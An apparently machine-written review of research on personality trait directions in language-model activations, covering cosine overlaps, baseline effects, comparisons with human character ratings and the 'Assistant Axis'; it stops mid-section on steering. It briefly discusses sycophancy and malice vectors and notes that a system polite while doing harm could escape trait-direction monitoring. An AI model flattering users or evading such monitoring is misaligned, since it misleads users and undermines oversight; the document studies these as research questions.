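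How closely trait directions line up depends on the model. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) applied Chen and colleagues' method to eight styles of reasoning, such as planner, solver and verifier, in four models.

| Model | Average cosine, ignoring sign | Participation ratio (maximum 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.27 | 3.74 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.42 | 2.68 |
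| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.48 | 2.83 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.55 | 1.85 |

The two Qwen models share the same pre-trained network, so differences in later training can apparently change how much the same set of traits overlaps. Overlap also depends on which traits are compared. The absolute cosine similarity was 0.75 between solver and verifier, but 0.18 between interpreter and planner.

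### Nearly perpendicular directions from regression

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that the directions for the Big Five personality traits were nearly perpendicular to one another in layer 18 of Llama 3.3 70B, and the other layers showed the same pattern. The researchers had the model fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, to score each character on each trait. They then prompted the model with each character's explanations of its answers, had it respond to ten general questions and instructions, and recorded the activations. Each trait's direction is the set of weights that best predicted the trait's scores from those activations in a linear regression.

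Regression can give perpendicular trait directions where a difference of averages would not. Suppose a model represents extraversion along its first coordinate and openness along its second, and characters who score one point higher on either trait score 0.6 points higher on the other, on average. The average extravert differs from the average introvert along (1, 0.6), and the corresponding direction for openness is (0.6, 1). The cosine between these two directions is 1.2/1.36, or 0.88. A regression that predicts extraversion from both coordinates gives (1, 0), because the second coordinate adds no information once the first is known. For openness it gives (0, 1), so the cosine between the regression directions is 0.

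Both answers are correct. The difference of averages captures every way extraverts and introverts differ, including in openness, while the regression finds the direction that predicts extraversion alone. A developer who wants to monitor one trait without false alarms from another would prefer the regression.

But the near-zero cosines in Llama 3.3 70B are weak evidence that the model represents the traits separately. Before the regression, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait. Each trait has ten questionnaire items with five possible answers each, so there are at most 41 different scores. An activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, so countless sets of weights would fit the 41 points perfectly. Weights that partly fit noise will be nearly perpendicular to one another for the same reason that random directions are. The averaging also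 weakens the separation shown in the toy example, because the average activation of highly extraverted characters already includes their above-average openness.

The directions carry some information about the traits, because they also separated adjectives that people associate with high levels of each trait from those they associate with low levels. The regression had not used these adjectives. Hoppe and colleagues' results show that regression does not always remove the overlap.

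### The case for a single global direction

In *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) computed a separate direction for each of 179 traits in an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B. They gave the model 1,500 general instructions, with and without a system prompt describing the trait, and took the difference between the average activations at layer 18. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* contrasts its own five axes with a "single global personality direction", which it attributes to the 2024 paper, although that paper doesn't argue for one.

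They then sorted the directions into 20 clusters, a number they chose themselves. Undesirable traits ended up in several of these. "Sadistic" and "murderous" share one cluster, "hostile" and "arrogant" another, and "apathetic" and "neglectful" a third. "Deceptive" and "dishonest" are grouped with "ambitious", "confident" and "resilient".

The principal components also suggest several axes. The first runs from neglectful (cosine 0.73) to strategic thinker (−0.69), and the second from amiable (0.77) to unsympathetic (−0.63). Murderous, violent and other extreme traits line up with the fifth. However, PCA with the usual mean subtraction could not have found a direction that all 179 traits share.

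The remaining evidence for a single direction comes from *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, which also found that the directions of highest variance for each trait tended to align across traits. But the data for every trait came from the same characters responding to the same prompts, and only the scores used to group the responses differed. The direction of highest variance would be similar whatever the labels were, so the alignment is not evidence of a common personality axis. The paper also concludes that this direction contains no information about the traits.

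### How the baseline changes the cosine

A trait direction is a difference between two averages, so its cosine with another direction depends on what researchers subtract. In the earlier example, two unrelated traits had a cosine of 0.5 only because the same neutral average, n, was subtracted from both trait averages, a₁ and a₂. That example assumed three perpendicular averages of equal length. If the averages are still perpendicular and both trait averages have length ‖a‖, the cosine is ‖n‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖n‖²). It is 0.8 if the neutral average is twice as long as the trait averages and 0.2 if it is half as long. These lengths exclude anything common to all three averages, because it cancels in the subtraction.

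A shared baseline also hides opposition. If one trait is the exact opposite of the other, then a₂ = −a₁. With every average of length 1, the dot product of a₁ − n and a₂ − n is a₁ · a₂ + n · n = −1 + 1 = 0. The two directions look unrelated. Subtracting each trait's own opposite instead of a neutral average gives the expected cosines in both cases:

| True relation between the traits | Both minus the same neutral average | Each minus its own opposite |
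|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact opposites | 0 | −1 |

The vectors for opposite traits in *PERSONA* have strongly negative cosines, which the extraction method may help explain. *PERSONA* extracted the vector for "consistent" by contrasting a prompt for conventional approaches with a prompt for innovative ones. If the prompts for "inventive" do the reverse, the method itself will make the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

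Even contrasts between opposites can share a baseline when one end of a trait is the model's default. Without steering, a judge scored Qwen2.5-7B's replies at 96.1 out of 100 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, but only 13.0 for nervous and 2.8 for careless. A prompt that asks for calm can therefore hardly change its replies. The calm vector may then be roughly the default minus nervous, and the dependable vector the default minus careless. Even if nervousness and carelessness had nothing in common, this approximation would give cosines of 0.5 for calm and dependable, 0.5 for nervous and careless, and −0.5 for calm and careless. The published values have the same signs but are larger in magnitude (0.751, 0.601 and −0.714), so the shared default could account for a good part of the overlap and real associations for the rest. This explanation works less well for outgoing and careless, because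 the unsteered model was near neither end of extraversion.

Allbert and colleagues computed each of their 179 directions by subtracting the same neutral baseline from a trait's average, which probably raises the cosines between the directions. The shared baseline does not affect their clusters or principal components, because subtracting the same vector from every average leaves the distances between traits unchanged.

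### Malice, sycophancy and hallucination

Cosines between the vectors for malice, sycophancy and hallucination are much harder to find, although several groups have extracted these vectors. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) tries to explain sycophancy as a mixture of ordinary personality traits. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, it derives directions for sycophancy and for the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to five traits similar to the Big Five. Comparing these directions would show, for example, whether sycophancy resembles agreeableness without honesty.

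Any cosine between two of the three safety traits would need careful interpretation, because it depends partly on the baseline prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the negative prompts for both sycophancy and hallucination simply encourage the model to be helpful, so those two vectors could have a cosine of 0.5 even if the traits were unrelated. The effect should be weaker for Izawa and colleagues' vectors, because their neutral prompts share only an opening sentence. Their target prompts follow the same template and open by describing an "Evil", "Sycophancy" or "Hallucination" assistant.

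A harmless trait with the same baseline would be a useful control. Izawa and colleagues extracted vectors for humour and passion with the same template. If the malice vector were no closer to the sycophancy vector than to the humour vector, the overlap between malice and sycophancy would reflect the template or a general departure from the default assistant, rather than something specific to harmful traits.

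The layer can matter even more than the baseline. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared directions for sycophantic agreement, where a model endorses a user's false claim, and genuine agreement, where the claim is true. To reduce the influence of any single dataset, the researchers computed differences of averages on nine datasets and took the main direction of the results. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.99 in layers 2–10, then fell to 0.07 by layer 25. A researcher who looked only at layer 5 would have concluded that the two kinds of agreement were the same. One possible reason is that the early layers represent only that the reply agrees, and later layers add whether the user is right.

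The direction for sycophantic praise stayed largely perpendicular to the directions for both kinds of agreement throughout. Izawa and colleagues' definition combines flattery and agreement, so a vector from a prompt based on it would mix at least two directions. Its cosine similarity with the malice or hallucination vector would depend on how much of each direction it contained.

### Removing the overlap

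When Bhandari and colleagues made all five of their trait directions perpendicular, the traits became less dependent on one another, but steering became substantially weaker. This suggests that the overlap between directions is not only an artefact of the method, since removing an artefact should do no harm. The team then separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. In their table, extraversion and openness exceed this threshold, as do agreeableness and neuroticism if the sign is ignored. Agreeableness and openness, the pair they give as an example of problematic overlap, do not.

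They think some traits share features of meaning, and that removing these features pushes the activation into a region it does not normally occupy. The loss of effect may also have a simpler explanation. Their cosines imply that removing the other four traits from the extraversion direction would leave about two thirds of its length. Even with the remainder rescaled to full length, a push of a given size would move the activation only two thirds as far along the original direction. Some weakening is unsurprising, and stronger steering might reverse it. To tell the explanations apart, one could steer with the perpendicular directions at higher strengths and, separately, with only the removed part.

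Hoppe and colleagues had a different aim, which was to steer several traits at once. They trained the directions in sequence. The first classifier sees ordinary activations. Each later one also sees activations that the researchers have steered along the earlier directions by random amounts. If v is an earlier direction, w the new one and α the random strength, the classifier's score for a steered activation is

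w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The second term varies at random and is unrelated to the trait in the text, so training pushes w · v toward zero. The cosines between traits fell sharply in Llama-3-8B, a Mistral model and a Qwen model.

The result was tested by steering Llama-3-8B toward high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness at the same time. GPT-4 then scored the replies on a scale from 1 to 5.

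| | Extraversion (aim: higher) | Neuroticism (aim: higher) | Agreeableness (aim: lower) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions trained independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Directions trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The independent directions nearly tripled perplexity but hardly changed the personality. Bhandari and colleagues' cosines, from the same dataset, suggest why the personality changed so little. Adding the directions for extraversion and neuroticism and subtracting the one for agreeableness gives a vector whose projection on extraversion is 1 − 0.456 − 0.246 = 0.298, so about 70% of the push toward extraversion cancels. The projection on neuroticism is 1.098, and the projection toward low agreeableness is 1.308. When Hoppe and colleagues steered with the independent directions, the three trait scores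 moved in the same order, by 0.12, 0.22 and 0.39. This comparison is rough because they steered each trait at its own layer and strength.

Sequential training reduces the overlap, but it also adapts each direction to the unusual activations that earlier steering produces. That adaptation could explain much of the improvement by itself. A fairer test of the overlap's effect would compare these directions with ones trained independently and then made perpendicular.

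The two outcomes are compatible. When a developer steers one trait, the part of its direction that it shares with other traits seems to contribute to the effect, so a judge's idea of extraversion probably includes some of what extraversion has in common with openness. When a developer steers several traits at once, these shared parts cause some of the steering effects to cancel and others to add up.

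The shared part may be related to the default assistant. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), the largest principal component across 88 trait directions had a cosine of about 0.52 with a direction for the assistant's identity at layer 20. The assistant direction therefore accounts for about 27% (0.52²) of that component's squared length, which is far more than chance would produce but leaves most of the component unexplained.

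## The structure of hundreds of traits compared with human impressions of personality

Finding out how many axes a model's character traits share requires a long list of traits, and the result is easier to interpret next to a similar one for people. Geng and colleagues compared trait directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with human ratings of fictional characters to see whether traits that go together in people's impressions also have similar directions inside the model.

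### Two maps of the same traits

The ratings come from an online quiz by the Open Source Psychometrics Project. Volunteers rate characters they know, such as Hermione Granger, on scales between opposites, such as cowardly and brave. About 3.4 million volunteers have contributed 77 million ratings. Geng and colleagues left out scales that describe something other than disposition, such as age, height or occupation, and scales with too few characters near either end. This left 414 scales and 2,000 characters.

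They then averaged each character's ratings on each scale. Two scales have a high correlation if the characters with high averages on one also have high averages on the other. The correlations for all pairs of scales form a matrix that shows how traits go together in people's minds. To check the matrix, they split the raters at random into two halves and built a matrix from each. The two matrices correlated at 0.998, so noise from individual raters has little effect on the matrix, but this check would not detect a bias that most raters share.

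For the model's map, they adapted Chen and colleagues' method. They subtracted the average activation for one end of a scale from the average for the other end, which avoids the shared neutral baseline that can inflate cosines. They also named characters in the prompts. One prompt tells the model that it is Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. For each end of a scale, they picked the five characters with the most extreme human ratings and had the model respond three times as each character to ten scenarios. A judge discarded responses that did not clearly show the intended end. Four people checked responses the judge kept, and their majority verdict matched the intended end for 79% and the opposite end for 6%. 385 scales had enough responses to give a direction, all from layer 20.

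### How well the maps match

A Mantel correlation measures how similar two such matrices are. One lists the human value for every pair of traits, lists the model's value for the same pairs in the same order, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Suppose there are only three traits:

| Pair | Human correlation | Model cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and warm | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Kind and clever | 0.1 | 0.2 |
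| Warm and clever | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The Mantel correlation here is high (0.997) because the pairs that score high in one list also score high in the other, even though the numbers differ.

The Mantel correlation across the 73,920 pairs of the 385 traits was 0.765. Each trait appears in 384 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the usual significance test does not apply. Geng and colleagues instead shuffled the trait labels in the model's matrix 10,000 times. The shuffled correlations averaged about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

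Some of the match could come from synonyms. If a list contains both "kind" and "kind-hearted", any system that encodes their meanings will get that pair right. Geng and colleagues therefore grouped scales with a human correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, and removed every pair within a group. The Mantel correlation for the remaining 79% of pairs was 0.708.

The match was closest for scales such as empath–psychopath (0.92) and poorest for activist–nonpartisan (−0.14). Geng and colleagues say that the model differs from people only on traits for which human ratings contain little reliable signal. That explanation fits the quiz's Coke–Pepsi scale but is less convincing for leisurely–hurried (0.15) or resigned–resistant (0.20), which describe ordinary behaviour.

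The character names in the prompts are a bigger concern, because Geng and colleagues chose the characters from the same human ratings that they later compared the directions with. If the kindest characters are also the most forgiving, the prompts for both traits will feature the same characters, and the two directions will be similar for that reason alone. This weakens their claim that they built each direction without any information about how the traits relate to one another. The prompts use five characters at each end of 385 scales, and only 877 different characters fill those 3,850 places, so each appears about four times on average.

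They also tried prompts that gave only the trait or only the character's name. The Mantel correlations below cover the 220 traits for which all three kinds of prompt worked.

| Prompt | Usable scales (of 402) | Scales where the harmful end failed (of 54) | Mantel correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 | 18 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 | 5 | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 385 | 0 | 0.775 |

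A character's name without any trait word gave a better match than the trait word itself, which is expected if the choice of characters carries information about how traits relate. Names may also help simply because the model acts out a trait more clearly as a known character, and traits with a clearer contrast between their two ends tended to match the human map better. The table is consistent with both explanations, so the correlation without names, 0.635, is the safest figure. Based on the squared correlations, the human map accounts for 40% of the variation in the model's map without names and 60% with names and traits.

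The match is still strong without names, but the 220 traits leave out many of the most relevant ones. When prompts gave only the trait, the model often failed to act out the harmful end of a scale, so the cleanest comparison has the fewest traits related to malice.

### Two large axes and many small ones

The first principal component of the 385 directions explains 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. Geng and colleagues call the first component intellectual competence, and it aligns with scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, vague–precise and factual–exaggerating. The second, social warmth, includes warm–cold, cruel–kind, forgiving–vengeful and joyful–miserable.

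Subtracting the average vector before PCA can hide a shared axis, but that is not a problem here. The order of the two ends of each trait scale is arbitrary, so a shared axis would point one way in some trait vectors and the opposite way in others. It would mostly cancel out in the average, so subtracting the average would leave it largely intact. If the traits varied along only one axis, one component would hold nearly all the variance, which is not the case for these traits in this model. The second axis is more than half as large as the first, so even the milder view that one axis dominates fits poorly.

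The two dominant axes also leave 41% of the variance unexplained, and it takes 21 components to explain 90%. There are two large components followed by a long tail of small ones, so the participation ratio of 5.16 should not be read as five axes of similar size. A direction with 59% of its squared length in the plane of the first two axes makes an angle of about 40° with that plane. Some traits will be closer to the plane and others almost perpendicular to it, so a developer who monitored only warmth and competence could miss a large change in a nearly perpendicular trait.

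Removing the first component, competence, from every direction lowered the Mantel correlation from 0.765 to 0.614, so the match does not depend on competence alone. Because this test did not remove warmth, it provides little evidence about whether the small components also resemble anything in human impressions.

Geng and colleagues did not extract directions for malice, sycophancy and hallucination as other groups define them. Their closest scales suggest that malice and hallucination belong to different axes, since cruel–kind aligns with warmth and factual–exaggerating with competence. Sycophancy could involve both axes, because a reply that flatters the user at the expense of accuracy might score high on warmth and low on competence. On a single scale of general goodness, these effects could cancel out. This is a guess from the meanings of the scales, but projecting a sycophancy vector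 onto the two components would be an easy test.

### Warmth, competence and the Big Two

Psychologists found a similar pair of axes long before language models. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) describes a 1968 experiment in which Rosenberg and colleagues had students sort 64 traits into groups likely to occur in the same person. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to map the traits, placing those that students often grouped together close to each other. The traits spread out along two nearly perpendicular axes, one social and one intellectual. The good end of the social axis had warm, sociable, good-natured and sincere, and the good end of the intellectual axis had intelligent, scientific, persistent and industrious.

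Fiske and colleagues call these dimensions warmth and competence. Warmth is about what someone intends toward others, and competence is about whether they can carry it out. The two are separate but correlated. People tend to assume that an individual who is good in one respect is good in the other, which psychologists call the halo effect. When people judge social groups, the correlation is often negative. In every country studied, for example, people saw the rich as competent but cold, and the old as warm but less competent.

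The human ratings that Geng and colleagues used have a third large dimension. In *Archetypometrics*, Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues analysed 464 scales from the same quiz and named each dimension after the character types at its ends. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) lists how much of the variance each dimension explains.

| | First | Second | Third |
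|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Fool to hero, 24.4% | Angel to demon, 20.4% | Traditionalist to adventurer, 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Competence, 37% | Warmth, 22% | Under 10% |

The first human dimension, from fool to hero, resembles competence, because the fool is weak, lazy and stupid and the hero is capable and intelligent. The second, from virtuous to depraved, resembles the moral side of warmth. The third runs from serious and predictable to playful and unpredictable. Together, the three human dimensions explain 59% of the variance, as much as the model's first two. The comparison is rough, because the two analyses used different lists of traits and prepared their data differently. The model's first axis may combine competence with seriousness, since the scale from ironic to profound also aligns with that axis.

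Another two-dimensional scheme, the Big Two, groups the Big Five into "stability" (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and "plasticity" (extraversion and openness). It is easy to confuse with warmth and competence, but the two schemes pair the traits differently. Judging by the adjectives on Rosenberg and colleagues' axes, the pairings are roughly as follows:

| Trait | Big Two | Warmth and competence |
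|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Stability | Warmth |
| Conscientiousness | Stability | Competence |
| Extraversion | Plasticity | Warmth |
| Openness | Plasticity | Competence |

Geng and colleagues' components support the second scheme, because they group diligence with knowledge rather than kindness. Bhandari and colleagues' cosines for the Big Five give the Big Two some support. With neuroticism reversed to emotional stability, they average 0.50 between traits in the same group and 0.32 between traits in different groups. But emotional stability is closer to openness (0.48) and extraversion (0.46) than to conscientiousness (0.41), the only one of the three in its group. Steering also gave weak support, as only 46% of the cases in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) matched the Big Two.

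### People, or the way people talk about them

Psychologists have long disagreed about what such dimensions describe. The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that much of the structure comes from language. Their evidence, as described by Romer and Revelle (1984) in *Personality Traits*, came from seven studies in which observers counted people's behaviours as they happened and later rated the same people from memory. The correlations among the later ratings closely matched the words' similarity in meaning (0.75 on average) but only weakly matched the correlations among the counted behaviours (about 0.25). Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that people remember friendly acts and helpful acts as going together largely because the words have similar meanings.

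Romer and Revelle blame the counting method, in which observers usually recorded each act under a single label. If an observer records an act that is both dominant and extraverted only as "dominant", the data will show no connection between the two traits. Romer and Revelle had observers rate each act on every category as soon as they saw it. The influence of word meanings on these immediate ratings fully explained their influence on later ratings from memory, which is good evidence that memory was not adding the structure. But the observers still relied on word meanings for the immediate ratings, so the experiment does not show that the same structure exists in behaviour independently of how people describe it.

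The problem remains current. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, quote D'Andrade's warning that scientists easily "confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language". They distinguish five reasons why ratings of two traits may correlate:

- The traits have a common cause, such as a genetic disposition.
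- One trait influences the other.
- The words overlap in meaning.
- Raters give better ratings to people they like.
- Some raters agree with any description more readily than others do.

Geng and colleagues averaged over many raters, which largely removes the last of these, along with personal likes and dislikes, but not attitudes that the whole audience shares. If nearly everyone dislikes a villain, they may rate him as both crueller and duller than his behaviour warrants.

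Geng and colleagues think the structure is latent in language and expect other models trained on human text to converge on it. That is plausible, but a match between the two maps cannot settle the older dispute over whether the structure describes how people are or only how they describe one another. A model trained on human writing should pick it up in either case. The training text probably also includes many discussions of the same fictional characters.

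The dispute may matter less for an AI assistant than for people, because the assistant's character consists of the text it produces. If writers associate coldness with cruelty much more than the two occur together in real people, a model trained on their writing could produce characters who are both cold and cruel. The two traits would then actually occur together in the model's output.

### Reading character from dialogue

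Geng and colleagues also tested whether their directions apply to text that the model did not write. They collected at least 300 words of quotations from each of 256 characters whose names they had not used in the prompts, and ran the quotations through the model. For each character, they correlated the average activation with each of the 385 directions to get a personality profile, which they could compare with the human ratings.

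The median correlation between the two profiles was 0.328 over all traits and 0.403 over the 195 traits on which the model's map best matched the human one. On those traits, 93% of the characters had a positive correlation. The correlation reached 0.77 for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*. When Geng and colleagues shuffled the trait labels 10,000 times, the shuffled median never came close to either observed median.

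However, shuffling traits does not show that the profiles are specific to each character. If the model gave every character the same profile, one typical of people in films, that profile would still correlate with most characters' ratings, provided the ratings have a lot in common. Shuffling the traits would destroy that correlation too. Comparing each character's dialogue with another character's ratings would be a better control.

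The method failed for characters whose speech differs from their personality. For Little John from *Robin Hood*, the correlation was −0.51. His lines are blunt, and the model's profile of him was cold and selfish, while people see him as a warm companion. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious, and the confident lawyer Denny Crane from *Boston Legal* seemed focused, although viewers know him as absent-minded. These errors suggest that the model was not just recognising famous quotations and relying on the characters' reputations, which should have given the right answers. They also show a limit of using trait directions for monitoring, because a system that is polite while doing harm could get a reassuring profile from its words.

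### How the list of traits shapes the axes

Geng and colleagues tested only one small model and did not steer it with the directions, so they do not know whether it uses this geometry when it writes. The sizes of the components also depend on which traits are in the list. Suppose a model has two perpendicular axes, every trait lies on one of them, and all the trait directions have equal length. If the list has 60 competence traits and 40 warmth traits, the first component will be competence, with about 60% of the variance. If the numbers were swapped, warmth would come first, even though the model had not changed. Competence may therefore lead in Qwen2.5-7B only because the quiz has more scales for it, or because those scales change the text more and have longer vectors. Vocabulary size also lines up with the first component, so part of "competence" could be the difference between formal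 and casual prose.

The match with human impressions also depends on the list of traits. The same method gave a Mantel correlation of 0.864, rather than 0.765, on a subset of 112 traits that survived the strictest filtering of responses. There is no reason to expect the same percentages from other lists, such as the 240 traits that Lu and colleagues analyzed with PCA.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) is an extreme case, studying only six personas in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two concern style (using emoji and writing in capitals), two identity (Indian culture and Chinese), and two behaviour (refusing and being frustrated). Malik and ElSherief interpret the first component of the six average activations as behavioural constraint, the second as identity and the third as style.

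These labels differ completely from warmth and competence, even though one of the models is the same. But this hardly conflicts with Geng and colleagues' result, because a list without a kind, cruel, clever or foolish persona could not have revealed those axes. The three labels also repeat the categories that Malik and ElSherief used to choose the personas. Each component runs between the two members of a category, for instance from refusing to frustrated, so it shows how the members differ rather than what they have in common.

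They also found that a single persona may need more than one direction to represent it. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish activations with and without the persona's instruction, removed the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. At layer 20, they had to remove 18–23 directions in the Llama model and 26–36 in the Qwen model.

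The number of directions probably overstates how complex a persona is. In principle, removing one direction, the difference between the two averages, makes the averages equal, so an ordinary linear classifier can no longer tell the two groups apart. But a classifier trained on limited data finds that direction only approximately, so the procedure may remove a single signal piece by piece. Even after all the removals in the Llama model, 12–25% of the length of the difference remained, depending on the persona. For the emoji persona, the first direction alone gave an average of 9.5 emoji per response, and all the directions together gave 13.5.

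## The Assistant Axis: where the default persona sits among other characters

Each direction in Geng and colleagues' map runs between the two ends of a trait scale, so the map does not show where the model's default character lies. Lu and colleagues instead mapped whole characters and looked for the assistant among them.

### From roles to a map

With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, from ordinary ones such as gamer and consultant to stranger ones such as oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. Every role gets the same 240 questions, which different characters would likely answer differently. For example, one question is about how they view people who take credit for others' work.

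The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all open and none of them in reasoning mode. For each one, Lu and colleagues did the following:

1. Have the model answer every question under each of a role's five prompts, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
2. Have an LLM judge sort the responses into three groups: the model fully plays the role, it shows some attributes of the role but still calls itself an AI, or it does not play the role at all.
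3. Discard the responses that do not play the role, and drop a role if neither of its other groups has at least ten responses.
4. Average the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the full performances, and separately over those of the partial ones. Each average is a role vector.
5. Subtract the average of all the role vectors from each of them and run PCA.

One role can therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". The totals were 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

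To represent the default assistant, Lu and colleagues also had each model answer the 240 questions once without a system prompt and four times with prompts such as "Respond as yourself". They left the average over these 1,200 responses out of the PCA and placed it in the resulting space afterward.

### Four components or nineteen

The table shows some of the roles at the two ends of each of the first three components.

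| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | Bohemian, trickster, bard – engineer, analyst, researcher | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster – evaluator, examiner, reviewer | Ghost, hermit, wraith – interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
| Second component | Chef, bartender, playwright – synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | Swarm, hive – procrastinator, amateur, teenager | Swarm, hive – teenager, amateur, fool |
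| Third component | Archaeologist, collector, composer – teacher, tutor, instructor | Caregiver, counselor, empath – hacker, spy, saboteur | Idealist, survivor, blogger – robot, mathematician, virus |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |

Each model has its own activation space, so cosine similarity between directions from different models is meaningless. Lu and colleagues instead measured how strongly the roles' alignments with each component correlated between models. Only the first component, which contrasts analysts with bards, is clearly common to all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between every pair. For the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and the others. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to theirs.

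Beckmann and Butlin call persona space "remarkably low-dimensional" and describe it as structured mainly by the assistant axis. Both 4 and 19 components are low compared with chance, since covering 70% of the variance would take well over 200 if the role vectors varied equally in all directions. But a developer who wants to monitor a model's character could easily track 4 components and would find it hard even to name 19, since Lu and colleagues already had trouble interpreting the second and third.

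These three counts also don't establish that the first component dominates, though all of them are compatible with it. In Llama, the nineteen components that cover 70% of the variance could each account for just under 4%, or the first could account for 60% and the next eighteen for about half a percent each. In Gemma, the first component must account for at least 17.5%.

The way the researchers built the role vectors may have made the first component larger. At least 173 roles in Gemma, 188 in Qwen and 102 in Llama contributed two vectors, one for a full performance and one for a partial performance in which the model still called itself an AI. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, with partial performances at +1 along the assistant direction and full performances at −1. The variance along that direction is then 1. If the characters also differ in warmth with a standard deviation of 0.8,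 the variance in warmth is 0.64. The assistant direction is therefore the first component, even though the characters in this example don't differ in how much they resemble the assistant.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the real first component also separates analysts from bards. But it might help explain why Llama needs so many more components. Llama often adopts a human identity as soon as a prompt assigns it a role, so it has fewer partial performances. A simple way to test this would be to run PCA on the full performances alone.

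Persona space also accounts for only part of how activations vary in ordinary use. Across 18,777 assistant responses from a chat dataset, its components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Some of the explained variance may not reflect character either, since a poem and a spreadsheet formula by the same assistant could differ along the same components.

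### The assistant's position and the definition of the axis

Lu and colleagues compared the default assistant with the range covered by the roles on each of the first ten components. The assistant was near one end of the range on the first component and fairly average on the other nine. Its distance from the nearer end was 0.03 on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the others, where 0 is the end of the range and 0.5 is the middle.

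The roles most similar to the default persona include generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. The most similar traits depend on the model: calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama. The three assistants therefore differ somewhat in character, although all lie at the same end of the first component.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis without using PCA:

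a = d − (1/|R|) Σ r for r in R

where d is the average activation of the default assistant and R is the set of role vectors from full performances. They computed it at every layer. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.60 at all layers of the three models, and above 0.71 at the middle layer.

A cosine of 0.71 means that the first component accounts for about half of the axis's squared length (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The other half could include any difference between the assistant and all the roles alike, such as the effect of playing a role at all. PCA cannot find such a difference because subtracting the average removes it.

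In some models, the axis also does not match the first component. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of Llama 3.3, the default assistant did not lie at either end of that component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the axis as a difference of averages. They call the axis the leading component of persona space in their original abstract, but in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they say only that it exists in several models' activation spaces.

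### The same analysis with traits

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles, using Chen and colleagues' method. Explaining 70% of the variance required four components in both Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama.

The first component was again similar across models, with correlations above 0.81. In Gemma and Qwen, it runs from calm, methodical and conscientious to edgy and mercurial. In Llama, it runs from diplomatic and supportive to flippant, petty and bitter. Lu and colleagues see this as further evidence that likeness to the assistant matters to how a model represents character.

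In Qwen, the trait vectors for transparent, grounded and flexible point toward the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, while those for enigmatic, subversive and dramatic point away from it.

The trait analysis depends more on the default assistant than it appears to, because the default is probably close to one end of many traits, as it was for calm and dependable in *PERSONA*. Suppose the default is one end of all 240 traits, half of the vectors point toward it and half point away, and the default and all the other averages are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Every vector then contains the default, with a plus sign in half of them and a minus sign in the rest. PCA would give a first component that runs almost exactly along the default and explains about 50% of the variance, even if edginess, bitterness and the other unassistant-like traits had nothing in common.

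The default persona is not at one end of every trait, and the other ends probably share something. But we should expect a first component with the assistant's traits at one end partly because of how the method works.

The later components are more informative about kindness. Qwen's first component is mainly about composure, while its third runs from callous and cynical to benevolent, forgiving and empathetic. Gemma's third component also contrasts empathetic traits with arrogant and dominant ones. Composure and kindness therefore seem partly separate in these two models, much as competence and warmth are in Geng and colleagues' analysis. In Llama, both composure and kindness seem to contribute to the first component.

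### What steering along the axis does

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects the identity a model adopts, using 50 roles near the axis's assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models typically play these roles while calling themselves an AI. The researchers gave a model one of four prompts for a role, then asked a question such as "What is your name?" or "Where did you come from?"

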